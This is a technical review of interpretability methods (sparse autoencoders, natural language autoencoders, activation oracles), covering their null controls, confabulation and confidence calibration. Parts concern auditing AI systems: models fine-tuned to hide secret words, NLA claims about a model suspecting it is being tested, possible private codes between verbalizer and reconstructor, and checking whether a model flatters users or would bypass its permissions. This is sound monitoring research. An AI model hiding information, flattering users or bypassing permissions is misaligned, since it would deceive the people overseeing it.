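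Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting point, two of them soft-frozen, and found that any two had the same top token for only 13.9 percent of latents in Gemma-2-2B. Differences between the autoencoders in which latents matter seemed to account for 7.6 percent of the variation in measured effects, but this share fell to about zero when all six were measured at the same tokens. In Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9 to 2.4 percent. The sample included only latents that were active in all six autoencoders at a common token. Among these latents, soft-freezing made little difference to which ones mattered most, which fits the view that soft-frozen latents learn much of what free ones do.

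The comparison with a random dictionary was just as fragile. Noël compared a trained dictionary's most rarely active latents with similarly rare latents from an untrained random one. The trained latents typically had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones. When Noël divided each effect by the size of the change made to the activation, the ratio was 1.69. Both results were statistically significant, so a researcher could use the same data to report either that training helps or that it hurts.

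### Reproducibility compared with a random dictionary

Another way to check a dictionary is to train a second one on the same network from a different random start. If the directions are properties of the network, both dictionaries should contain them. The usual measure takes each latent in one dictionary, finds its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other, and averages these values. Even two random dictionaries score above zero, because each latent is compared with many others and only the best match counts, so a score has to be compared with the value expected by chance.

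Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured how closely separately trained dictionaries agreed over the course of training, using a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. At that point, agreement between the dictionaries was still indistinguishable from agreement between random ones. It kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and leveled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random value of about 0.30. A dictionary taken at epoch 20 would therefore have depended mostly on its initialization.

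*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes the same problem in autoencoders trained with limited computing power. Their reconstruction can look fully trained while the similarity between their directions is within 1.5 percent of the random value. With longer training, the directions come to match first, followed later by when the latents are active and what they do.

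This kind of test could detect what the standard scores miss in the soft-frozen decoder. Suppose two soft-frozen autoencoders start from different random directions, and training turns one latent in each as far toward the same feature as the constraint allows. The random parts are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the two latents is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If two freely trained autoencoders both learned the feature, the cosine would be near 1.

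However, low agreement does not prove that latents are meaningless. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reviews a geometric argument for expecting some disagreement. If a concept takes up a plane, one autoencoder may cover it with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another with the same pair turned by 45 degrees. Both pairs describe the plane equally well, so a test that compares planes would find perfect agreement. But the best cosine between a direction in one pair and a direction in the other is 0.71, which a test of single directions would count as poor agreement.

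### Removing and swapping latents

Two latents can also point the same way but be active on different inputs, so matching directions is not enough. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what matched latents do. Li removed a latent from an image network's activations, recorded the change in the network's output, and did the same with the closest match from an autoencoder trained with a different random seed. The error was

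(squared distance between the two changes) / (squared size of the first change)

and a pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A match whose removal had the same effect at half the strength would just pass.

Of the 2,560 matched pairs, 12, 41 and 70 percent passed in three settings. When the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. Li also matched trained latents at random, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed. Finally, Li kept every direction but shuffled the encoder weights among the latents. The directions matched perfectly, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

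A random dictionary had practically no chance of passing this test, so the zeros show only that the test isn't lenient. A pair of directions can hardly pass unless their cosine is about 0.87 or more, and a random dictionary will almost never contain a direction that close to a trained latent. The range from 12 to 70 percent among trained dictionaries is more informative. In the worst setting, even latents with closely matching encoder and decoder directions failed in 208 of 512 cases, so a label written for a latent in one dictionary may not apply to its counterpart in another.

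A stricter null control draws its random latents from the same trained dictionary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* does this for a small network that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The usual procedure identified five families of concepts that recurred across random seeds, including an option's moneyness (how its strike price compares with the current price), interest rates and the skew of past volatility. The researchers then patched each family's latents by replacing their values, measured how much the forecast changed, and compared this with the effect of patching randomly chosen latents.

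Moneyness had 4.49 times the effect of its random baseline. The other four families had no more effect than random latents, though past skew seemed to matter in combination with moneyness. Probes could still predict several concepts from those four families using the latents, explaining 27 to 49 percent of their variance on new data. A tool that reported what the network uses only when the effect exceeded that of matched random latents would therefore abstain on four of the five families. Several of those abstentions would be mistakes if the tool were meant to report only what the latents encode.

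## Natural language autoencoders and the claims they make up

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) puts an activation directly into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of that model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. But NLA explanations contain many false statements, and training does little to remove them.

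### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation they want explained, and the verbalizer then generates an explanation token by token. The reconstructor is cut off after the layer the activation came from. It processes the explanation, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

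A language model that has never been given an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes the features a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

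Reinforcement learning follows. For an activation h, the verbalizer writes several explanations, and each one earns the reward

−‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the activation rebuilt from it. Training makes the explanations with above-average rewards more likely, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm start's writing helps keep the text readable. The reward itself doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved.

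Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The warm start typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

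### False details on a true theme

To measure confabulation, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. A smaller Claude model then split the NLA's explanations into claims and checked them against the text. The explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the passage referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle. Like this one, most false claims were at least somewhat related to the text. About 64 percent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about details.

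The researchers also ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text. Claims in the final explanation were more often true if they had appeared at earlier tokens too. The researchers therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to a specific claim if it recurs.

These checks cover only claims about the input text. An NLA may also output the claim that the model suspects it is being tested, which the text can't confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims became less frequent, or at least no more frequent, when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the same would happen if the activation encoded only the benchmark's format. Devbunova's probe for evaluation awareness had this problem.

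### Rebuilding an activation is a weak check on single claims

The reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from the explanation, so false claims should not help it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim hurt more if it was related to the text, presumably because naming the wrong chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history. Both trends were noisy in individual texts, so the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

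Later tests suggest it is very weak. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took explanations from the NLA that Anthropic released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and replaced single claims with false alternatives. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the method misses some claims that matter. It detected only 28 percent in a control with topics the activations were known to encode. Reconstruction still worked when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations, but it failed when he masked their content words, so the score seems to depend on the gist.

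Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the same model's reconstructor to choose between explanations. The reconstructor rebuilt a vector from each candidate, and the method selected the candidate whose vector was closest to the real activation. It selected the right explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. When the alternative was a copy of the right explanation with one claim made false, it selected the right one 60.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 47 to 73 percent that includes chance.

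One of these copies changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright". This moved the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to its existing error of about 22 degrees from the real activation. The error therefore grew by only about 0.06 degrees, which is also the average increase that Denamganaï measured for copies with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, so rewording a true explanation increased the error far more than making one of its claims false.

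Šekrst and Geld conclude that successful reconstruction shows that a text identifies an activation, but not that the text describes it correctly. A passport number likewise identifies a person without describing them. In principle, a verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code in which false statements encode true information. Dingeto found such codes in small artificial NLAs. The evidence from larger NLAs is more reassuring, since paraphrasing the Claude NLAs' explanations or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly.

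### Useful explanations with mostly false claims

Lek and colleagues measured an explanation's usefulness separately from its accuracy, using one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges. The utility judge receives only the explanation and answers questions about the source text, such as its topic or the tense of a sentence. The source-support judge receives both the explanation and the source text, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The writing judge receives only the explanation and counts unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages.

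They evaluated four NLAs released by Anthropic and three that they had trained themselves with the same recipe:

| Model under study | NLA | Classification accuracy | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | released | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | released | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | released | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | released | 82.7% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | retrained | 79.7% | 83.7% |
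| Gemma-3-12B | retrained | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | retrained | 77.5% | 81.3% |

The two columns are compatible because the classification questions are mostly about general properties. Suppose the text is a hostile review of a hotel in Porto, and the explanation describes a hostile review of a restaurant in Madrid that quotes a waiter. Someone reading only the explanation will get the sentiment right, even though the restaurant, the city and the waiter are invented. The percentage of false claims leaves out predictions about upcoming text and claims about the model's reasoning, because the judge couldn't check either.

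In the three retrained NLAs, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues combined the share of false claims and the number of writing defects into an index. Over training, this index's correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations don't prove that better reconstruction requires more confabulation, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

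The explanations became more specific during training. The researchers measured this with pairs of similar texts that give different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. They measured how much more likely the judge was to answer correctly after reading the right explanation than after reading the other text's explanation. This gap widened considerably in the first few hundred training steps, mainly because the wrong explanation misled the judge more. The benefit of the right explanation over no explanation grew much less.

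### What the average activation hides

Lek and colleagues also show that the reward can overlook true information. Let H be an activation, z an explanation and μ(z) the average of all activations that fit z, weighted by how often the verbalizer writes z about them. Activations and guesses both have length 1, so for any guess u,

‖H − u‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 H·u

Averaged over the activations that fit z, this becomes 2 − 2 μ(z)·u, which is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ(z). The lowest possible average loss is therefore

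2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

This depends only on the average activation, so an explanation that narrows down the possible activations without changing their average can't reduce the loss, even with a perfect reconstructor.

In the paper's example, the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The average is (0, 0), so the lowest loss is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities. The other two also average to (0, 0), so the loss is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

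Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5), with a typical noise of 0.6 in each coordinate. Without an explanation, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are almost equally likely, and the best guess is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), so the best guess becomes (0.91, 0). The error falls to 0.01, so the explanation now earns a reward. Flow-NLA adds up such rewards over many noise levels.

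Flow-NLA cut the share of unsupported or contradicted claims in all three retrained models, from 83.7 to 71.9 percent for Qwen, 77.8 to 60.8 percent for Gemma and 81.3 to 72.8 percent for Apertus. Classification accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in each case. This is a real improvement, but most claims are still unsupported or contradicted.

The formula doesn't fully explain the improvement, because it shows why some true statements get no reward but doesn't show why false ones get any. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their new reward can still favor unsupported wording. They also changed how the reconstructor starts and how it scores explanations, and they caution that the whole difference can't be attributed to the reward.

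### How much depends on the warm start

During reinforcement learning, Flow-NLA's share of false claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so much of the confabulation was already there. This is probably because Claude writes the warm-start summaries from the text itself, while the verbalizer gets only one activation. The verbalizer learns to produce names and quotations like those in the summaries, even when the activation doesn't contain them.

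Lek and colleagues review an experiment that varied the warm start for Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, Claude wrote summaries that were false but related to the text. After reinforcement learning, the NLA trained on these summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained on ordinary summaries. Only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible, meaning true of the text, compared with 7.6 percent for the ordinary NLA. Reinforcement learning had also lowered the ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims, which was 21 percent after the warm start.

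The false summaries still contained information. Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, and its inventions stayed close to the subject. A reconstructor can learn which texts tend to go with which inventions, so it can work even when the claims are false. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, but it shows that summaries with nearly equal reconstruction scores can differ tenfold in accuracy.

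Reinforcement learning did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. In another version, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add this to all its explanations, then stopped within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it didn't help distinguish them. A false detail that varies with the activation can help, and reinforcement learning does not penalize details that do.

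Rewarding accuracy directly seems to have a different side effect, which is to make explanations vaguer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 compare explanations with the source text, and added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. When they did this throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, but apparently because it had become less specific. For example, one text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola University Chicago, while the one trained with the extra reward wrote of a "likely university setting".

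Leaving out the university's name is sensible if the activation doesn't contain it. But the explanation doesn't mark the omission, so the reader can't tell whether the NLA found no name or left one out because it might be wrong. Bazzani and Mossing therefore applied the extra reward only in the last 50 of 550 training steps. This substantially improved accuracy and made the explanations only slightly vaguer. However, the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

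### Vectors with nothing to describe

All these error rates come from real activations, so they don't show whether an NLA would abstain when given a vector of random numbers. For a real activation, an NLA could drop a false detail and keep the theme. A random vector has no theme, so the NLA would have to abstain from the whole explanation.

The forum post *Exploring generalization in NLA's* appears to be the only published test on random vectors. Its author trained an NLA on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and had the verbalizer describe Gaussian noise. The reconstructor turned these descriptions into vectors, which the author compared with real activations to see how well unrelated descriptions would score. Descriptions of real activations scored higher in all 28 layers, including those the NLA wasn't trained on. In a second control, the author paired each activation with the description of a different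 text. The correct pairs scored higher in all layers except the first two and the last.

This shows that the descriptions depend on the activation, but the post gives only the reconstruction results, not what the verbalizer wrote about noise. There seems to be no published count of how often an NLA declines to describe a random vector, or test of an NLA on a network with random weights. The standard recipe gives little reason to expect abstention, because the warm start pairs every activation with a summary and later training rewards reconstruction.

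The reconstructor can't check single claims, but it might still detect noise. It has learned to produce vectors that resemble real activations, so its output should be almost perpendicular to a random vector. For vectors of length 1, the squared error would then be about 2. With an FVE of 0.7, the average squared error on real activations is at most 0.3, because guessing the average activation gives an error of at most 1. De Schamphelaere and colleagues saw a similar gap between real activations and random directions when they searched for passages to match each. The forum post didn't measure the error on noise, because it compared the rebuilt vectors with real activations instead of the noise.

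Dingeto's artificial NLAs provide some evidence about missing content. He trained small models on templated stories and marketplace scenes, and took activations at a point where the model hadn't yet read some of the details. The activation couldn't contain those details, yet in every run the NLA confidently gave a value for each of them, with accuracy no better than chance. These NLAs are far simpler than the released ones, but the test has a known right response, which is to describe the details the model has read and abstain on the rest.

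A vector can also have a meaning even if it is unlike any real activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the four released NLAs sums and differences of activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", although the NLAs had been trained only on single activations. When the activations came from the words' own positions, 80 to 87 percent of the explanations named the expected fourth word, here "queen", and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. Associations with the added words don't explain this, because the combined vector still led the NLA to mention "queen" 77 to 82 percent of the time in cases where the activation for "king" alone never did.

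An NLA that abstained on every unfamiliar vector would therefore withhold many correct answers. The same applies to a cutoff on reconstruction error, so researchers would have to test it on meaningful combinations like these as well as on noise.

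## Activation oracles and whether their confidence can be trusted

Researchers can ask an activation oracle questions they already know the answers to, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" This makes it easier to check than an NLA, whose descriptions are open-ended. An oracle could in principle also reply that the activations don't contain the answer, but the original oracles weren't trained to express uncertainty. *Activation Oracles* reports that they frequently answer even when their confidence is low.

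### What an oracle receives

The oracle is a copy of the network under study, called the target model, with a small trained add-on. Its prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations come from, then one question mark per activation as a placeholder, then the question. After the oracle's second layer, each activation v from the target enters at its placeholder, where it changes the oracle's own activation h to

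h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20). Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), so h′ is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). If v were (0, 0.2), h′ would also be (3, 9), so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length.

This spares researchers from adjusting the scale for every layer and type of vector. It also removes information about the vector's original size, which the oracle could have used to decide when to abstain. Researchers sometimes give an oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's, to learn what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning changed almost nothing, the difference is tiny and may be mostly noise, but it reaches the oracle at the same strength as a large one. The formula also can't take a vector of zeros, the obvious way to represent "nothing", because it would divide by zero. It keeps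 the proportions within a vector, so a concept that is weak compared with everything else in the activation stays relatively weak.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. It answers questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone to use, and yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. It also predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from. Every example has a definite answer, which the oracle must give whether or not the activations contain it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) criticize the questions about instructions because the answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations, so the training may directly reward guessing. The summaries at the start of an NLA's training have the same problem.

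Oracles can still find things that other tools miss. Some researchers test them on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. On one set of these models, an oracle found the word 21 percent of the time, even though it had never been given activations from a fine-tuned model before the test. The best earlier method that reads activations found it 4 percent of the time.

### Reading the activations or guessing

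A correct answer doesn't prove the oracle found it in the target's internal state. Much of the oracle's training is predicting nearby tokens, so it may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, as any language model could given that text. Researchers call this text inversion.

In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li and others tested whether tools can read facts from a model's activations that aren't in the prompt. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then took activations from prompts that contained only a person's name, so reconstructing the prompt wouldn't reveal the facts. Earlier tools of the same type as activation oracles did only slightly better than chance, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

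*Activation Oracles* rebuilt the test with 100 invented people. An oracle might have to name Maria Silva's favorite food from the prompt "My name is Maria Silva". For the open models, oracles answered about 14 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 5 percent for untrained copies. The figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35 percent. The oracles therefore get some information from the activations that isn't in the text. But the activations may not contain most of these facts in a readable form, since even linear probes reached only 25 percent on a related dataset. If so, the oracles should have abstained on many of the questions.

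In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the released Qwen3 oracles on problems closer to safety work. The oracles were at or near chance in three tasks where text inversion can't help. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written any of it, they gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem. If a model's reasoning never mentioned the user, they couldn't reliably tell when it had changed its answer to suit the user. And when a logic puzzle lacked key information, they couldn't identify what was confusing the model.

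According to Torrielli and colleagues, about half of the oracles' free-text answers in a study by Jakkli and colleagues were too generic to check. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to revise its reasoning, but an experiment with edited reasoning suggests that their correct answers mostly restated keywords near the activation.

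An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers mostly reflected what it had learned in its original training. Anthropic's post introducing the method describes a subtler case. Suppose a target model has registered several properties of a user but hasn't inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion itself, and a reader would wrongly attribute it to the target. A simple check is to ask the oracle the same question without any activations. Jakkli and colleagues want this check to become standard, along with tasks that rule out text inversion.

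Some of the failures may come from how researchers score the answers. According to Bauer and colleagues, oracles based on Qwen models often answer "no" whatever the question. If an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 when a model is flattering the user and 0.1 when it isn't, its probabilities separate the two cases perfectly, but it always answers "no" and gets only half of a balanced test right. In their test for this kind of flattery, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50 percent but an AUROC of 0.83, so its written "no" was weak evidence that flattery was absent.

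### Five ways to measure confidence

Torrielli and colleagues used the secret-word task to compare five measures of an oracle's confidence. They fine-tuned 20 copies of each target model, each to hide a different secret word. They used 100 prompts for the target and three wordings of the question for the oracle, which gave 6,000 trials per measure for each of four oracles. The oracles received activations from the last ten tokens of the target's prompt, but not its text.

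- Answer probability is the probability that the oracle assigns to the tokens of its answer.
- Agreement comes from sampling 20 answers at random. The most common one becomes the answer, and its share of the samples becomes the confidence.
- For the stated number, the oracle writes how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.
- For label probability, the oracle chooses among five labels from "very low" to "very high", and the confidence is the probability it gives to "very high".
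- In forced choice, the researchers score all 20 candidate words and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. The highest-scoring word is the answer.

Each cell below gives accuracy and then calibration error, both in percent. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B | AUROC |
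|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 64.6 / 7.8 | 53.3 / 8.0 | 59.0 / 9.0 | 55.0 / 13.1 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement (temperature 1.0) | 40.2 / 5.7 | 22.5 / 14.7 | 21.9 / 17.7 | 42.9 / 13.4 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Answer probability | 41.4 / 25.5 | 23.4 / 13.1 | 21.7 / 3.7 | 43.3 / 15.1 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Label probability | 41.4 / 42.5 | 23.2 / 6.9 | 21.7 / 18.1 | 43.3 / 8.8 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Stated number | 41.4 / 58.2 | 23.4 / 75.3 | 21.7 / 78.3 | 43.3 / 56.2 | 0.40–0.53 |

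The confidence that an activation oracle states is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In two trials with a target that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle answered once correctly and once incorrectly, and stated 100 percent confidence both times. Confidence measured by agreement was 75 percent for the right answer and 10 percent for the wrong one. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" in practically every trial but was right in only 21.7 percent of them, a gap of 78.3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. On Qwen3.6-27B, stated confidence was on average higher for wrong answers. The probabilities of the confidence labels do contain a signal, because "very high" is almost always the most likely label, but its probability varies with whether the answer is right.

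Forced choice has the highest accuracy because it removes competing words. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates, and the oracle instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. In 32 to 48 percent of these trials, depending on the oracle, forced choice found the secret word. So the oracle often had some information about the word that didn't show up in its free-text answer.

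Agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are. At a low temperature, an oracle repeats itself even when it is wrong. On Gemma-2-9B, the calibration error was 61.3 percent at a temperature of 0.3 and 4.0 percent at 1.75. Agreement of 75 percent therefore doesn't mean a 75 percent chance of being right unless someone has tuned the temperature using known answers. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers are usually enough to tune it.

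They recommend a method according to what an auditor knows:

| | No labeled examples | Labeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers known | Forced choice | Forced choice |
| Free text needed | Agreement at temperature 1.0 | Agreement at a tuned temperature, or rescaled answer probability |

Labeled examples are less useful for correcting the oracle's confidence if the real secret differs from them. The Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" in 83 percent of trials but "rock" in only 12 percent. When the researchers rescaled its answer probabilities using a random half of the trials, the error on the other half was about 2 percent. When they rescaled using ten of the words and tested on the other ten, the error was about 13 percent. An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no labeled examples of it, so the second test is closer to an auditor's situation.

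The researchers also varied the strength at which the activations enter the oracle, from half to one and a half times the usual value. Answers that stayed the same were more likely to be right on three of the oracles, but not on Gemma-2-9B.

### A secret in every trial

Every target model in these experiments was hiding one of the 20 words, so every trial had a right answer. The results show which measures separate right from wrong answers in that case, but not how confident an oracle would be when there is nothing to find, as with a random vector or activations from a model without a secret.

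Forced choice is the riskiest method here. It always returns a word, and its 20 probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input. Given an empty input, an oracle with no preference among the words would assign each 5 percent, and an auditor could see that it had found nothing. But an oracle may be biased toward "moon", and it would then give a confident answer to an empty input. Agreement has a similar weakness, because an oracle that falls back on the same few answers, as the Qwen3 oracles did in arithmetic, can answer consistently even when the input is empty.

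Calibration also depends on what share of the models have a secret. Suppose an oracle's answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time on models with a secret. An auditor then uses the same oracle and method on a collection in which half of the models have no secret, and answers reach 80 percent confidence just as often on those models. Only 40 percent of the answers at that level would be right.

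Torrielli and colleagues reason that without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. All four oracles did better than that with activations. This argument shows what accuracy to expect without activations, but not how confident the oracle would be, which an auditor needs to know to set a threshold for abstaining.

Even a blank answer isn't a reliable abstention. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave blank outputs 14 percent of the time, though its targets always had a secret. Across all trials where its free-text answer named none of the candidates, forced choice produced the right word 39 percent of the time.

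### Keeping only answers that agree

Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and abstained unless at least eight agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but kept only 19.4 percent of the trials. Out of 1,000 trials, the rule would keep about 183 of the 466 right answers and about 11 of the 534 wrong ones. A lower threshold would keep more of both.

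Better training can reduce invented details without discarding answers. Bauer and colleagues wrote new training questions about what the target model would do next in its reasoning, supplied activations from five layers at once and doubled the injection strength, among other changes. At first the oracle invented details more often, which the researchers attribute to its making more specific claims. Its score for avoiding invented details then rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. Supplying activations from more tokens also helped, presumably because the relevant information is often spread over many tokens.

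### Confidently blind to one word

An oracle can also be confident and wrong about something that the activations clearly contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on activations from those copies. The oracle trained on a copy that hid "leaf" became especially bad at finding that word.

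The effect was clearest for targets that gave hints and whose fine-tuning data were all about the secret word. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word in 94 percent of trials. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it in 71 percent, and those trained on a model with the same secret named it in 35 percent. When a target hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while an oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

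A probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the word, so the information had reached the oracle. The word then became less and less likely as an output in the later layers. Switching off the oracle's add-on in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word. Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact mechanism. One possible explanation is that a trace of the word was present throughout the oracle's training and never helped it answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

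These oracles often gave a high probability to some other word, so a rule that abstains at low confidence would let many of their errors through. The situation is also plausible, because an auditor who suspects a model of hiding something might well train an oracle on that same model.

### Do oracles help predict behavior?

Secret words are artificial, and they favor oracles because they are unusual concepts that don't appear in the text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether oracles and other tools help explain behavior that nobody planted. Their method, CHIVE, collects 30 responses from a model to each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real conversations. An AI agent looks for unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

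For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30. The claim that renaming the parameters changes the behavior can therefore be checked against measurements. Karvonen and colleagues counted such a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

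Another language model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also consult one tool up to five times. They could read the target's activations but not change its prompt or activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the predictors' AUROC was:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
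|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the predictors did better with any of the tools, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. More tool calls, more tokens per call and an automated overnight search for better prompts made no difference for Opus. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either.

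The main reason seems to be that the outputs rarely connected cause and effect. They usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior, but the predictor could already see these in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's outputs in detail because, unlike an oracle's, they don't depend on the predictor's questions. Statements that the feature caused the behavior appeared in the outputs the predictor requested for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but adding them to the predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

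This doesn't show that the outputs were false or that the tools are useless for other purposes. Most of the behaviors were simple, and anyone with access to the model could have run the experiment instead. Anthropic uses such tools in its safety reports for questions that no experiment can easily settle, such as whether a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. In their summary for the company's blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that such a finding is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it regarded doing so as illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools only as suggestive evidence.

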